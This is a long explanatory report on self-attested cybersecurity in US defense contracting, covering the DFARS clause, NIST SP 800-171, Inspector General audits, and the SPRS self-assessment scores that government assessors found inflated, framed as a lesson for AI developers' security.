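# Self-Attested Cybersecurity in US Defense Contracting, the Move to CMMC, and What It Predicts for AI Developers

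## A security requirement without a check, 2009 to 2017

Self-attested cybersecurity in US defense contracting means that firms working for the Department of Defense declare for themselves that they protect the government's sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon began requiring this protection in its contracts in November 2013, and for years it accepted a firm's signature on the contract as enough. It later built a program of outside inspection, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), but suspended the program's main phase in July 2026. This history is relevant beyond defense because the companies that train the most capable AI models also vouch, in large part, for their own security.

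### What contractors hold and why others want it

Weapons begin as drawings, specifications, test data and software. Much of this material is unclassified and is stored on the ordinary networks of manufacturers, small suppliers and universities. A separate industrial security program governs classified files.

The Department of Defense's *Statement from Undersecretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Frank Kendall* (2013) describes the theft of unclassified data on requirements for defense systems, concepts of operations, designs, engineering, and production and manufacturing capabilities. Kendall said that thieves had targeted contractors throughout the supply chain and that the stolen data gave potential adversaries "benefits in time and money". A state that copies a design saves the research behind it, and a state that reads the concept of operations also learns how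 US forces plan to use the weapon. Kendall named no country and no particular theft.

The government calls such material controlled unclassified information, or CUI. *Network Penetration Reporting and Contracting for Cloud Services* (2017), a set of questions and answers for contractors from the Department of Defense, defines it as unclassified information that holders must safeguard, or share only within limits, under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. *Protecting the DoD's Unclassified Information*, a set of Pentagon slides, traces the category to an executive order of 4 November 2010 and a federal regulation of 14 September 2016. A public registry at the National Archives lists what the category includes, from personal and health records to export-controlled data. The important entry for defense is controlled technical information, which has a military or space application and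 is subject to government restrictions on its use and release.

Defense contracts use a narrower term, "covered defense information", for CUI connected to the contract. Either the Pentagon marks the information and gives it to the contractor, or the contractor creates, collects or stores it as part of the work. So a firm can be required to protect a drawing that its own engineers made.

### The clause from 2013 to 2016

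The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) sets the Pentagon's purchasing rules and provides standard clauses for its contracts. *DoD Publishes Final Rule Requiring All Contractors and Subcontractors to Safeguard Unclassified*, a client note from the law firm Hogan Lovells, traces the security clause to a notice of 3 March 2010 and a proposed rule of 29 June 2011. The 2011 proposal had two levels of protection, "Basic" and "Enhanced", and covered a wide range of unclassified information. Many of the 49 respondents objected that the Pentagon was acting before a government-wide policy on controlled unclassified information (CUI) existed for industry.

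The Pentagon narrowed the scope in its final rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2013), which took effect on 18 November 2013 and protected only controlled technical information. The rule created clause 252.204-7012 ("the DFARS clause"). The clause came with a table of selected security controls from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written for the federal government's own systems. A contractor could leave out a control if it explained in writing why the control did not apply or what equivalent measure it used instead.

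The Pentagon estimated that the 2013 rule would affect 6,555 contractors. It was less sure how many cyber incidents they would report. Its 2011 proposal assumed 0.5 reports per company per year, but it raised the estimate to five based on figures from a voluntary reporting program. One commenter put the rate at about 70.

*Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2015), an interim rule the Department of Defense issued on 26 August 2015, addressed network penetrations and cloud services. Congress had by then ordered contractors to report penetrations of their networks. The rewritten clause covered CUI more broadly and replaced the table of controls with NIST SP 800-171, a standard NIST had drawn up that June for organizations outside the federal government. A second *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2015), issued on 30 December, gave contractors more time to implement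 the standard.

The final version followed on 21 October 2016. Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016), contractors had to implement NIST SP 800-171 "as soon as practical, but not later than December 31, 2017". The Pentagon exempted contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products. It refused to exempt small firms, reasoning that a lost file does the same harm whatever the size of the company that loses it.

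Nobody knew how many firms the deadline applied to. The Department of Defense revised its estimate to 12,000 small businesses with direct contracts, but conceded that it could not count the small subcontractors because no system tracked which contracts contained covered information or which firms passed it on. Any later check would first have to identify the firms.

### What a contractor had to do

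Contractors' core duty is to provide "adequate security". *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a later version of the clause, keeps the 2013 definition of that term, which is protective measures in proportion to the probability and consequences of loss, misuse, or unauthorized access or modification. Because that definition alone would leave nearly everything to judgment, the clause also sets a minimum, NIST SP 800-171, and requires contractors to go beyond it where they reasonably determine that a known risk calls for more.

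The standard contains 110 requirements, according to the accounting firm Aprio's *What Are the Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements for Department of Defense* (2021). They fall into 14 families, including access control, staff training, incident response and physical protection. Under the 2016 rule, contractors normally had to follow the edition in force when the Pentagon invited bids. A later change, summarized in *Class Deviation* by the industry body ND-ISAC, fixed the standard at Revision 2.

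Three of the requirements give an idea of the whole:

- Requirement 3.5.3 calls for multifactor authentication. A user must prove identity in at least two different ways, for example with a password and a physical token, so that a stolen password alone does not open the network.
- Requirement 3.13.6 tells the firm to block network traffic by default and to let through only what it has expressly permitted.
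- Requirement 3.1.21 limits the use of the company's portable storage devices, such as USB drives, on outside systems.

NIST wrote the requirements in terms of results, so that firms could meet them with equipment they already owned. The Department of Defense told contractors that most of the work was setting policies and processes and configuring computers carefully. For instance, a company decides how often its staff must change their passwords and then sets the system to enforce the interval. A small firm can install software updates by hand where a large one needs automated tools. The Pentagon expected that firms already meeting the 2013 table would typically need new software or hardware only for multifactor authentication. This flexibility kept costs down but left room for honest disagreement about whether a firm had met a requirement. One commenter on the interim rules asked how to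 obtain an official interpretation when the Pentagon and a contractor read the standard differently. The reply did not describe a procedure for obtaining one.

A contractor could request an exception if it thought a requirement did not apply or if it had an equally effective alternative. It made its case in writing to the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract. The Pentagon's chief information officer then decided, typically within five business days.

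The clause's other main requirement was that contractors report a cyber incident through a Pentagon web portal within 72 hours of discovering it. The definition of an incident included "potentially" adverse effects on a system, so a firm could not wait for proof that data had been taken. Commenters called the time limit unrealistic. The Department of Defense answered that a firm should send whatever it knew within 72 hours and add the rest later. The firm also had to submit any malicious software it isolated and, on request, give the department access to its equipment for forensic analysis. To make reporting less risky, the rule provided that a report was not by itself evidence of inadequate security.

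Incident reports could have shown the Pentagon where protection was weak. But the 72-hour reporting deadline started only when a company discovered an incident, and a company that did not monitor its network might never discover one.

The duties also applied down the supply chain, an arrangement procurement officials call flow-down. A prime contractor, which deals directly with the Pentagon, had to put the clause unaltered into every subcontract that involved covered information, and each subcontractor had to do the same with its own suppliers. When commenters asked how the Pentagon would enforce this below the first tier, it replied that enforcement was the prime contractor's job. A supplier that refused the clause could not have the information on its systems.

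Prime contractors had few ways to enforce the security requirement on their subcontractors. Subcontractors reported incidents directly to the Pentagon and had to give the prime contractor only the report number. The two companies had to negotiate anything more.

### Three ways of checking, and the one the Pentagon chose

A buyer has several ways to check whether a supplier meets a security standard. Under self-attestation, the supplier examines itself and states that it complies. This costs little and reaches every supplier at once, but a supplier loses business if it reports that it falls short. In a government audit, such as one that examined several defense contractors in 2019, public officials inspect the systems themselves. The officials have no stake in a good result, but a small staff can visit only so many companies. Under third-party certification, the model the Pentagon later adopted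 in CMMC, an independent private firm does the examination. The number of examiners can then grow with demand, but a new conflict of interest arises wherever the supplier chooses and pays its examiner.

The Pentagon did check the security of companies that sold it cloud services. With narrow exceptions, they needed a provisional authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency before they could win a contract, and they had to admit government representatives to their facilities for audits and inspections. The same 2016 rule covered contractors' own networks but imposed no such checks on them. Even when a contractor stored covered information with an outside cloud company for its own purposes, the contractor had to ensure that the provider's security matched the federal baseline.

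In 2013 several commenters pointed to the lack of oversight and certification, and two asked who would carry out audits. The Department of Defense answered that existing penalties for breach of contract still applied, and that the office administering each contract would make sure the contractor had a process for meeting the standard. Audits were left to the contracting officer's discretion, with no schedule or dedicated staff.

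Three years later respondents raised the matter again, asking what would make an organization compliant and who would verify it, how and how often. "No new oversight paradigm is created through this rule," the Department of Defense replied. The rule required no certification, and the contractor agreed to the contract's terms by signing it. An official who wanted more could rely on existing procurement rules or write extra requirements into individual contracts.

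In its answers of January 2017, the Department of Defense said it would not give "any credence" to third-party assessments or certifications, and that it was up to the contractor to determine whether its systems met the requirements. A firm could hire help to implement the standard, but it did not need anyone else to assess the result. *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information*, a Pentagon handout for a training conference that spring, repeats the position. The policy may have been partly meant to protect small companies from consultants selling worthless certificates, since both documents refer to firms "professing" to provide such services. But it also meant that a contractor that paid for a serious independent assessment could not use it to show the Pentagon that its systems met the requirements.

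Better security did not reliably win contracts either. In 2013 the Department of Defense ruled out using superior safeguards to choose between bidders. The 2016 rule let individual buying offices consider compliance if they stated the method in the invitation to bid, but the clause was not designed for that. In an ordinary competition, a firm that had met all 110 requirements therefore had no advantage over one that had only promised to meet them.

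Signing these terms is also a weak form of attestation. The firm commits to a course of conduct, but no one has to state how many of the requirements it has met as of a given date.

### A plan could count as implementation

As the deadline approached, the meaning of "implement" became an urgent question. The answer depended on two documents that NIST SP 800-171 requires. Requirement 3.12.4 calls for a system security plan, in which a contractor describes its systems and how it meets, or plans to meet, each requirement. Requirement 3.12.2 calls for a plan of action, in which the contractor lists the requirements it has not yet met and explains how and when it will meet them. Procurement officials often call the plan of action a POA&M, for "plan of action and milestones".

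The 2016 rule gave these documents a modest role. The clause mentioned the system security plan in connection with extra measures for special circumstances and for "individual, isolated, or temporary deficiencies". This allowance is sensible because software changes, equipment fails, and, according to one question submitted to the Pentagon, almost no system in industry or government is fully compliant all the time.

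The allowance grew in 2017. According to the law firm Sheppard Mullin, Pentagon officials explained at an industry day on 23 June and in later programs that "compliance" by 31 December meant having a completed system security plan and plans of action for the controls the contractor had not yet implemented. On this reading, contractors had to document their security controls by the deadline but did not have to finish implementing them. A firm with 60 requirements in force and 50 on its plan of action could call itself compliant, and so could a firm with 50 in force and 60 on its plan.

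Shay Assad, the Pentagon's director of procurement policy, followed with a memorandum in September. He advised companies to have a system security plan in place, along with any associated plans of action, to document implementation by the deadline. In its newsletter *As Deadline for Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance Looms DOD Acknowledges Industry Gaps*, the law firm Wiley read the memorandum as an acknowledgment, if not an express statement, that contractors might not have compliant systems in time. Pillsbury, another law firm, cited it as authority for the view that the two plans could fulfill the standard. Pillsbury advised prime contractors to collect both documents from each relevant subcontractor by the end of the year, which the clause had never required.

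The memorandum gave examples of how buying offices could use the plans when they chose contractors, wrote contracts and administered them, according to Inside Government Contracts (2017), a legal blog. An office could, for instance, ask bidders for parts of a security plan and make them binding. But Jackson Kelly's *DoD Issues New Guidance for Selected Portions of DFARS 252.204-7012* notes that the guidance prescribed no format for the plans and acknowledged that the clause did not require the government to monitor implementation. Officials would have needed a visit, or at least a test, to find out whether a contractor had described its network accurately.

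During the transition, for each contract awarded before 1 October 2017, the contractor had 30 days to send the Pentagon's chief information officer a list of the security requirements it had not implemented. The lists contained only requirement numbers and were also self-reported. Still, the Department of Defense had meant to use them to track progress across the industry and identify the requirements that gave firms trouble. Contractors did not have to send lists for contracts awarded from October onward, because they were all supposed to have implemented every requirement by the end of the year. They now recorded any remaining gaps in plans they wrote and kept themselves, which the Pentagon saw if it asked.

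## What thefts and audits revealed, 2018 to 2023

The deadline for implementing NIST SP 800-171 passed on 31 December 2017. In January and February 2018, hackers broke into a Navy contractor's network and copied 614 gigabytes of data on submarine warfare. The theft became public on 8 June, and that day the Secretary of Defense asked the department's auditors to find out whether contractors were protecting CUI. Until then, the Pentagon had largely left contractors to judge this for themselves.

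### The theft of undersea warfare data

The Washington Post first reported the theft, citing unnamed officials, according to DW. Investigators blamed a division of China's Ministry of State Security based in Guangdong province, SecurityWeek reported. The victim, a company that Navy officials did not identify, worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Newport, Rhode Island, which researches and develops submarine systems and underwater weapons.

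Many of the stolen files concerned a closely held project called Sea Dragon, which Defense News' *Chinese hackers steal sensitive Navy program data* (2018) describes as an effort to develop a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines. Other accounts, including Fortune's *Chinese Hackers Steal Sensitive Data on U.S. Subs and Missiles* (2018), list submarine communications data among the stolen material, and SecurityWeek mentions information on sensors and cryptographic systems.

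The contractor kept all of this on its unclassified network. According to HotHardware's *Chinese Hack US Navy Contractor And Steal Secret Weapons Program Data*, the individual files were unclassified but might count as classified when combined. If so, the contractor's defenses were only part of the problem, because related files had also accumulated on a network never meant to hold classified information, where a thief could take them all at once.

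The public accounts rely on unnamed officials who spoke to the Post. A theft also does not prove that the victim had broken its contract, because a firm that meets all 110 requirements can still lose data to a state intelligence service. Finding out whether contractors were doing what they had promised required inspecting their networks.

### The Inspector General's audit of 2019

The Secretary's request went to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog. In March 2018, the office had already reported that seven Missile Defense Agency contractors did not consistently apply the required controls on unclassified networks holding technical data about missile defenses. The new audit covered the whole department and ran from June 2018 to May 2019. The office published the results that July in *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned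 Networks* (2019).

The auditors began with 12,075 companies that held Pentagon contracts worth $1 million or more. They asked the contracting offices which contracts required a company to keep CUI on its own systems, put the answers in random order and took the first company listed under each part of the department. Of the 26 contractors this gave them, they excluded 17 because the contract had expired, involved no CUI, or had the company working on government equipment. So the offices' information about who held sensitive data was wrong or out of date in about two cases out of three.

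The auditors added a company they had examined before, for a total of ten. One of the ten also turned out to use government equipment, which left nine contractors whose own security they could test.

| Weakness | Contractors with it, of nine |
|---|---|
| Computers slow to lock when idle, or too many password attempts allowed | 8 |
| Incomplete use of multifactor authentication | 7 |
| Weak passwords | 7 |
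| Late repair of known software flaws | 6 |
| Poor protection of CUI on removable media such as USB drives | 6 |
| No proper logging or review of system activity | 3 |
| Access to data beyond what a user's job required | 3 |
| No scans for software flaws | 2 |
| Gaps in physical security | 2 |
| No supervision of an outside firm that protected the network | 1 |
| No proper record of cyber incidents | 1 |

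The figure for multifactor authentication understates the problem. All nine contractors fell short when the auditors arrived, and two fixed the problem during the audit. Two of the nine did not use it at all, and the other seven had not enabled it on some workstations.

To measure how quickly firms repaired their software, the auditors compared two scans of the same network taken weeks or months apart. The published report blacks out most of the results but gives them for a contractor of the office that oversees weapons testing. A July 2018 scan of the contractor's network listed 638 vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an attacker could exploit. In September, 432 of them remained, including 37 critical and 333 high-severity ones. One of the high-severity flaws had been known since December 2015. A Navy contractor had not applied a fix available since 2011.

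Several of these firms also lacked the required records of their security gaps. The Pentagon's lenient 2017 interpretation allowed contractors to have such gaps as long as they recorded them in a plan of action. An official at one company told the auditors that it had no such plans for its open vulnerabilities because there were too many to track, and an official at another said that keeping a full list would take too much effort.

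System security plans were also poor evidence of compliance. A Missile Defense Agency official believed that two of the agency's contractors were fully compliant because each had a plan for addressing its weaknesses. The auditors had reported in May 2017 that one of the two required only one proof of identity from users, such as a password, and 18 months later it still had not finished installing multifactor authentication. It had set up activity reports on 18 of its more than 200 devices. It locked users out after three wrong passwords but, to reduce its help desk's workload, allowed them three more tries every 25 minutes indefinitely.

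### How much the audit proves

Two of the highest counts in the table are open to challenge because NIST SP 800-171 sets no minimum password length and no time after which an idle computer must lock. The auditors applied the Pentagon's rules for its own systems, 15 characters and 15 minutes, while acknowledging that these did not bind contractors. They counted a firm with 12-character passwords among the failures. They accepted that five firms had met the intent of the standard on failed logons, because those firms had weighed the risk before setting a limit. The Pentagon's deputy chief information officer rejected the recommendation to impose the stricter rules on contractors, arguing that federal regulations forbade agencies to add their own requirements to the common standard for CUI.

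The findings on multifactor authentication and software repair are better supported. The standard explicitly requires multifactor authentication, and the auditors mostly judged repairs by the contractors' own policies. One company had promised to fix serious flaws within 48 hours but left five unfixed for months.

A sample of nine companies is too small to estimate what share of the industry was failing, and the auditors called it nonstatistical. Their method gave a small agency as much weight as the Army. It also left out firms with only small contracts, and it drew on a list of contracts the Pentagon had awarded directly, so it did not sample subcontractors.

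Even this small sample makes it hard to believe that the failures were isolated cases among firms with direct contracts. Excluding the two firms that the auditors already knew had trouble with multifactor authentication, all seven of the others lacked full coverage at the outset. If half of all comparable contractors had met the requirement, a simple random draw of seven would have had a one in 128 chance of including none that did. The actual draw was not that simple, so the calculation is only a rough guide. The failures also involved basic measures, which the Pentagon's chief information officer had said in July 2018 could prevent the overwhelming majority of reported incidents.

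### Few reports of incidents

According to the audit, 126 contractors reported 248 cyber incidents to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center from March 2015 to June 2018. The incidents ranged from stolen laptops and accidental disclosures to intrusions in which attackers removed data. In 84 of them, the companies could not tell whether personal information was involved.

Contractors filed about 75 reports a year, far fewer than the Pentagon had expected. Its 2013 rule was based on five reports a year from each of 6,555 contractors, or more than 32,000 in total. Even the earlier assumption of half a report per company would have produced more than 3,000 a year.

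The estimates may have been poor, since the Pentagon had little to base them on. But three of the nine contractors did not properly generate or review the logs that would show an intruder's activity, so some break-ins probably went unreported because nobody noticed them. A low number of reports did not show that contractors were secure.

### What the contracting offices had not done

The auditors found as much fault with the Pentagon as with the companies. Its contracting offices put the DFARS clause in their contracts but had no process for checking a company's network before or after awarding a contract. They did not reliably tell contractors which category of CUI a contract involved, or mark the documents that contained it. The department had no system for tracking which contractors held CUI. The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that the department therefore did not know how much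 of its information contractors held and could not determine whether they were protecting it.

The officials gave different explanations. The Army Corps of Engineers' representative for one contract did not know the clause and had seen no need to ask for a security plan. An Air Force official was waiting for direction from a task force that the Secretary had set up in October 2018. The Missile Defense Agency thought it had no contractual authority to inspect contractors' networks. A lawyer for the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command, which buys the Navy's communications and computer systems, considered the contractor's self-certification sufficient oversight.

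Much of this followed from what the Pentagon had told its commands and contractors. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, pointed out that at the June 2017 industry day the department had decided against on-site compliance assessments. The command had written all its contracts on that basis, so it would need each contractor's agreement to add inspections. An official at one of the audited companies had heard from the chief information officer's staff that the department would continue to rely on self-certification.

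The Navy objected that the auditors were blaming contracting offices for failing to follow a policy that did not exist. The auditors partly agreed, conceding that no rule required the offices to verify anything when the audit began. A November 2018 memorandum had since encouraged on-site assessments, but an official in the Pentagon's pricing and contracting office, which writes purchasing policy, acknowledged that the offices did not have to follow it. The Pentagon had also named a lead agency in May 2018 to oversee CUI at contractors, but that agency had not started this work by February 2019.

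Limited money and staff were another obstacle. Transportation Command said it lacked the resources for site visits, and the Army warned that monitoring a contractor's network could cost too much. The agency that administers many of the Pentagon's contracts said it could not review every company it oversaw and would have to choose which ones based on risk.

One case suggests that contracting offices could be slow to fix a specific problem even when they knew about it. In November 2016 an employee of a contractor for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction, sent a monthly status report containing classified information, which ended up in unclassified email and a commercial cloud service. The agency investigated but did not make sure that the contractor had removed every copy, and neither told the Pentagon's industrial security agency. Classified material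 remained exposed for almost two years, until the auditors followed up in September 2018.

The audit contained 49 recommendations. Centrally, the auditors wanted the pricing and contracting office to require officials to assess contractors before and during a contract, keep an accurate record of which contractors held CUI, and act against those that fell short. The office agreed, but at publication the auditors classed 25 of the 49 recommendations as unresolved, mostly because the responsible officials had not said how they would verify that a particular contractor had corrected its weaknesses.

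### Research contractors in 2022

A second audit examined universities and companies that did military research. The auditors worked from January to October 2021, mostly by video link because of the pandemic. A 2020 rule required many contractors to report a self-assessed security score, so the auditors could compare those scores with their own findings.

They chose 15 of 15,187 research contracts and assessed ten contractors. As in 2019, some of the chosen contracts fell away because the contractor held no CUI or the work had ended. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) reports at least one weakness at every contractor:

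- Five did not use automated controls to protect CUI on removable media.
- Four did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords.
- Four left user accounts active after long periods without use.
- Three did not find and deal with software vulnerabilities in good time.
- Two did not encrypt CUI on their workstations.
- Two lacked physical security controls.
- One did not monitor its network traffic or scan properly for viruses.
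- One had no plan for responding to an incident.

The contractor with the monitoring problem had turned off its firewall's logs and alerts. Its administrator said that few people had access to the project and that he trusted them. He could not schedule weekly full virus scans because the organization shut down its computers outside working hours to save money, and he had run his last quick scan 30 days before the auditors' visit. He corrected both settings afterwards. Other contractors also fixed problems during or soon after the audit, which suggests that at least some of the gaps were easy to fix once an outsider pointed them out.

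The totals look better than those of 2019, but they do not show that the industry had improved, because the auditors examined different contractors and a somewhat different set of controls. The largest figure is also disputed. Officials at the Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains ships, argued that the standard lets a contractor control removable media through policies and training alone. The auditors replied that such rules do not stop someone intent on stealing data. That is sensible as a view of security, but the standard's guidance says that organizations "can" use technical and nontechnical controls, so some of the five may have had a fair case that they complied.

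All ten contractors had assessed themselves. Three reported low scores. Five others reported scores above a figure redacted in the published report, and the auditors found weaknesses at all five. Officials had not verified the security of eight of the ten contractors, and four of the ten contracting officers had not asked for a security plan. The auditors concluded that relying on a contractor's self-assessment "is not an effective method for determining compliance".

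The comparison is a limited test of accuracy. A firm could score high and still disclose the few requirements it had not met, and the published report does not compare each weakness with the contractor's own answer. The comparison does show that a buyer who looked only at high scores would have missed real problems.

The auditors asked the pricing and contracting office to direct contracting officers to check contractors whose contracts predated the 2020 rule. The office's director refused, saying that the change would require new rules and negotiations and place a heavy burden on the department. He added that all ten contractors had submitted their scores, so the Pentagon already had the benefit that the rule was meant to provide. The auditors answered that contracting officers could already have the government review a contractor's plan or examine its systems without a new rule. The two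 sides still disagreed when the report came out.

### The same weaknesses, and the recommendations left open

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (30 November 2023) brings together findings from five audits of 29 contractors since 2018. One of the audits, from June 2020, covered the Pentagon's artificial intelligence data and technology and included two contractors. The report also draws on five fraud investigations in which the office had advised the Justice Department.

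Most of the weaknesses were familiar. Contractors failed to find or repair software vulnerabilities in four of the five audits and in all five investigations. They failed to enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords in four audits and two investigations, and to generate and review activity reports in three audits and four investigations. In every audit, the Pentagon's contracting officials had no process for verifying compliance.

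These tallies show which problems recurred but give little indication of how many contractors had them. A weakness counts for a whole audit even if only one company had it. The investigations concerned contractors already suspected of misrepresenting their security, so a high failure rate among them is unsurprising. The auditors also tested only selected requirements, chosen for their importance, so a contractor could have passed those without meeting all 110.

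The review also lists the recommendations on which the Pentagon had not completed action by 1 October 2023. There were 24:

- Fourteen came from an audit published that June, and most of them dealt with how the department marks CUI and trains people to handle it.
- Three came from the 2022 audit. They asked officials to confirm that three particular research contractors had fixed their weaknesses.
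- Seven came from the 2019 audit and had been open for 1,531 days.

The DoD Office of Inspector General describes the 24 open recommendations as a fifth of the 116 it had made on contractors' cybersecurity weaknesses, but the two figures count the June 2023 audit differently. The 116 include only one recommendation from that audit, while the 24 include 14. Counted consistently, at most 11 of the 116 were still open.

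By that measure, the Pentagon had done most of what the auditors asked. Officials had finished following up on individual contractors' repairs, but the seven recommendations still open from 2019 were the ones that applied beyond the audited companies. Two called for stricter rules on passwords and idle computers, which the chief information officer's staff opposed. The pricing and contracting office had accepted the other five in 2019. Four of those would have required contracting offices to assess bidders and contractors, validate their compliance, use risk to decide whom to check, and take action against those that failed.

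The fifth was the accurate account of which contractors held CUI. In 2019 the pricing and contracting office offered a quarterly list of contracts containing the DFARS clause. A Navy official had already pointed out that the clause did not show who held CUI, because it was required in all contracts. Four years later, the Pentagon still had not satisfied its auditors that it knew which companies it would need to check.

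## Contractors grade themselves: reported scores from 2019 to 2025

The Pentagon's first reform kept self-assessment but required a numerical score. From 30 November 2020, a firm that had to meet NIST SP 800-171 needed that score in a government database before it could win a contract.

Work on the score began while the Inspector General's auditors were still visiting contractors. On 5 February 2019 the Pentagon's acquisition chief directed the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) to find a uniform way of assessing a whole company rather than checking it contract by contract. The agency's assessment team, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), began its pilot program in June 2019, according to slides by DIBCAC (2020). DCMA's *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* describes the team as the Pentagon's main way of assessing contractors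 against the standard. Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center* reported that the team was grading some firms before any rule required them to report a score.

### How the score works

The US Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* reproduces the Pentagon's assessment method in its version of 24 June 2020. A contractor starts with 110 points, the number of requirements in the standard, and subtracts points for each requirement it has not met. NIST had not ranked the requirements. The Pentagon weighted them by the harm a gap could do:

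- A gap costs 5 points if it could let an intruder exploit the network or remove CUI on a large scale. Failing to limit who can log on is one example, and failing to control USB drives is another.
- A gap costs 3 points if its effect is specific and confined. Unencrypted CUI on a phone puts that phone's data at risk, but not the data on the network.
- A gap costs 1 point if its effect is limited or indirect, as when a firm reuses a former employee's user name too soon.

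Only two requirements earn partial credit. A firm loses 5 points if it has no multifactor authentication, but 3 if it has it only for remote users and administrators. It loses 5 points if it does not encrypt CUI where the standard requires it, but 3 if its encryption is not validated under the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). Validation applies to the specific software or hardware that does the encrypting, so a product can use an approved algorithm and still lack validation.

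The lowest possible score under these weights is −203. With the two partial-credit requirements counted at their largest deduction, 44 unmet requirements subtract 5 points each, 14 subtract 3 each and 51 subtract 1 each. The deductions total 220 + 42 + 51 = 313 points, and 110 − 313 = −203.

Those figures cover 109 of the 110 requirements. The remaining one, the system security plan, carries no points because the assessor works from the plan and cannot produce a score without it. A firm that met only this requirement could post a score of −203.

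The scoring method gave no credit for planning to fix a gap, despite the Pentagon's lenient interpretation in 2017, and a firm without the necessary plans of action lost an additional 3 points. But the method did not change contractors' duties under the DFARS clause, so a company could still call itself compliant with a score well below 110.

### A worked score

A hypothetical machine shop has 40 employees and a system security plan. It assesses itself against the standard and finds six gaps, all of which it has listed in a plan of action.

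| Gap | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 110 |
| Multifactor authentication for remote users and administrators only (3.5.3) | −3 | 107 |
| Encryption without FIPS validation (3.13.11) | −3 | 104 |
| No control over USB drives (3.8.7) | −5 | 99 |
| No scans for software flaws (3.11.2) | −5 | 94 |
| No test of its response to an incident (3.6.3) | −1 | 93 |
| No bar on reusing old passwords (3.5.8) | −1 | 92 |

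The shop reports a score of 92. Extending multifactor authentication to all its staff would raise the score to 95, but extending it to only three-quarters of them would leave the score unchanged. Removing multifactor authentication entirely would lower the score to 90.

Suppose a government assessor then visits and finds that nobody reviews the activity logs, that the shop fixes known software flaws months late, and that it keeps no inventory of its computers. The shop loses 5 points for each. It loses another 3 because it had no plans of action for gaps it did not know about, which brings its verified score to 74.

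The total score is a poor guide to how many requirements a firm has met. A firm that missed six one-point requirements would score 104, while one that missed six five-point requirements would score 80. A firm could meet 88 of the 110 requirements and still score zero if the 22 it missed were worth five points each.

### What contractors had to report

The Department of Defense made the score compulsory in an interim rule of 29 September 2020, which took effect two months later. It issued the rule without the usual prior public comment, citing urgent and compelling reasons. The rule also introduced a clause for CMMC, the certification program meant to follow.

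Two other additions dealt with the scores. Provision 252.204-7019 required bidders to have an assessment, normally no more than three years old, for each computer system that was relevant to the contract and had to meet NIST SP 800-171. Purchases solely of off-the-shelf products were exempt. Clause 252.204-7020 required contractors to give government assessors access to their facilities, systems and staff, and barred them from awarding a subcontract involving CUI unless the subcontractor also had an assessment on file. Contracting officers had to check for a score before awarding or extending a contract.

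Each firm entered its total score, the date of the assessment and the date by which it expected to reach 110 in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), a Pentagon database on suppliers. It did not enter which requirements it had missed, so an official who saw a 92 could not tell whether the missing 18 points concerned USB drives or multifactor authentication. Companies could look up only their own scores, so prime contractors had to ask their suppliers for theirs.

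The rule provided for assessments at three depths:

| Assessment | Who does it | What it involves | Official confidence in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The contractor | A review of its own system security plan | Low |
| Medium | Government assessors | A review of the contractor's documents and a discussion with its staff | Medium |
| High | Government assessors | The same, plus a demonstration that the safeguards work as described | High |

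Any of the three satisfied the rule, and the rule set no minimum score. A firm could post −100, promise to reach 110 in two years, and remain eligible. At the time, the score also did not affect the supplier risk ratings that the database generated daily, according to *DoD Digs In Its Cyber “SPRS”*, a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The only gap that disqualified a bidder outright was a missing security plan, because a firm could not post a score without one.

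A low score could still hurt a contractor, because buying offices could see it and the Department of Defense wrote that the calculation "may well determine whether or not the company is awarded the contract". Contractors therefore had a reason to report high scores, and the department officially had low confidence in the scores they reported.

The Pentagon was unlikely to check a contractor's score. It counted 39,204 companies a year that won contracts containing the DFARS clause, though it could not tell how many of them handled CUI. It planned 200 medium and 110 high assessments a year. At that pace, assessing each company once would take more than 120 years, not counting subcontractors.

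The difference in effort helps explain the plan. The Department of Defense estimated that a high assessment would take a contractor 420 hours, a medium one eight hours, and a basic one 45 minutes, at a cost of $74.31. The basic estimate covered only adding up the points and submitting the total. The department assumed that contractors already knew which requirements they had not met, but the 2019 audit had found companies that did not track their own weaknesses.

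### What the government found when it checked

The earliest figure comes from the interim rule. By September 2020, nearly three years after the deadline for implementing the 110 requirements, 36 percent of the contractors that had undergone on-site high assessments had shown that they met all of them.

DIBCAC's director, Nick DelRosso, gave more detail on 27 September 2022 at an online meeting of the Cyber AB, the body that accredits CMMC assessors. Two companies that advise contractors on security published accounts of his talk. According to one of them, Etactics, the average self-assessed score was between 90 and 100 in 2019 and fell as more firms reported. DelRosso's team was not surprised, since the first firms to report had probably paid the most attention to the standard.

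He then compared the scores that 16 contractors had given themselves with the results of medium assessments of the same firms. The contractors' scores averaged 56.125, and the government's averaged −57.75.

No requirement is worth more than 5 points, so to produce that 114-point gap, government assessors must have rejected at least about 23 requirements per firm that the contractors had counted as met. Of the 313 points a firm can lose, contractors reported losing 17 percent, while assessors found they had lost 54 percent.

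Sixteen firms are a small group, and neither account explains how DIBCAC chose them. A medium assessment reviews documents rather than testing the network, so a company whose security was better than its paperwork would have scored badly. Some of the 114 points may therefore reflect poor descriptions of safeguards that existed, but an outsider cannot tell how many.

DIBCAC announced on 1 March 2022 that it would begin medium assessments. *CMMC Update* (Snodgrass, 2022) reports that over the next four months, 156 contractors that no assessor had yet visited lowered their own scores by more than 100 points. One went from 110 to −203. Some other scores rose substantially, but DelRosso did not give a number.

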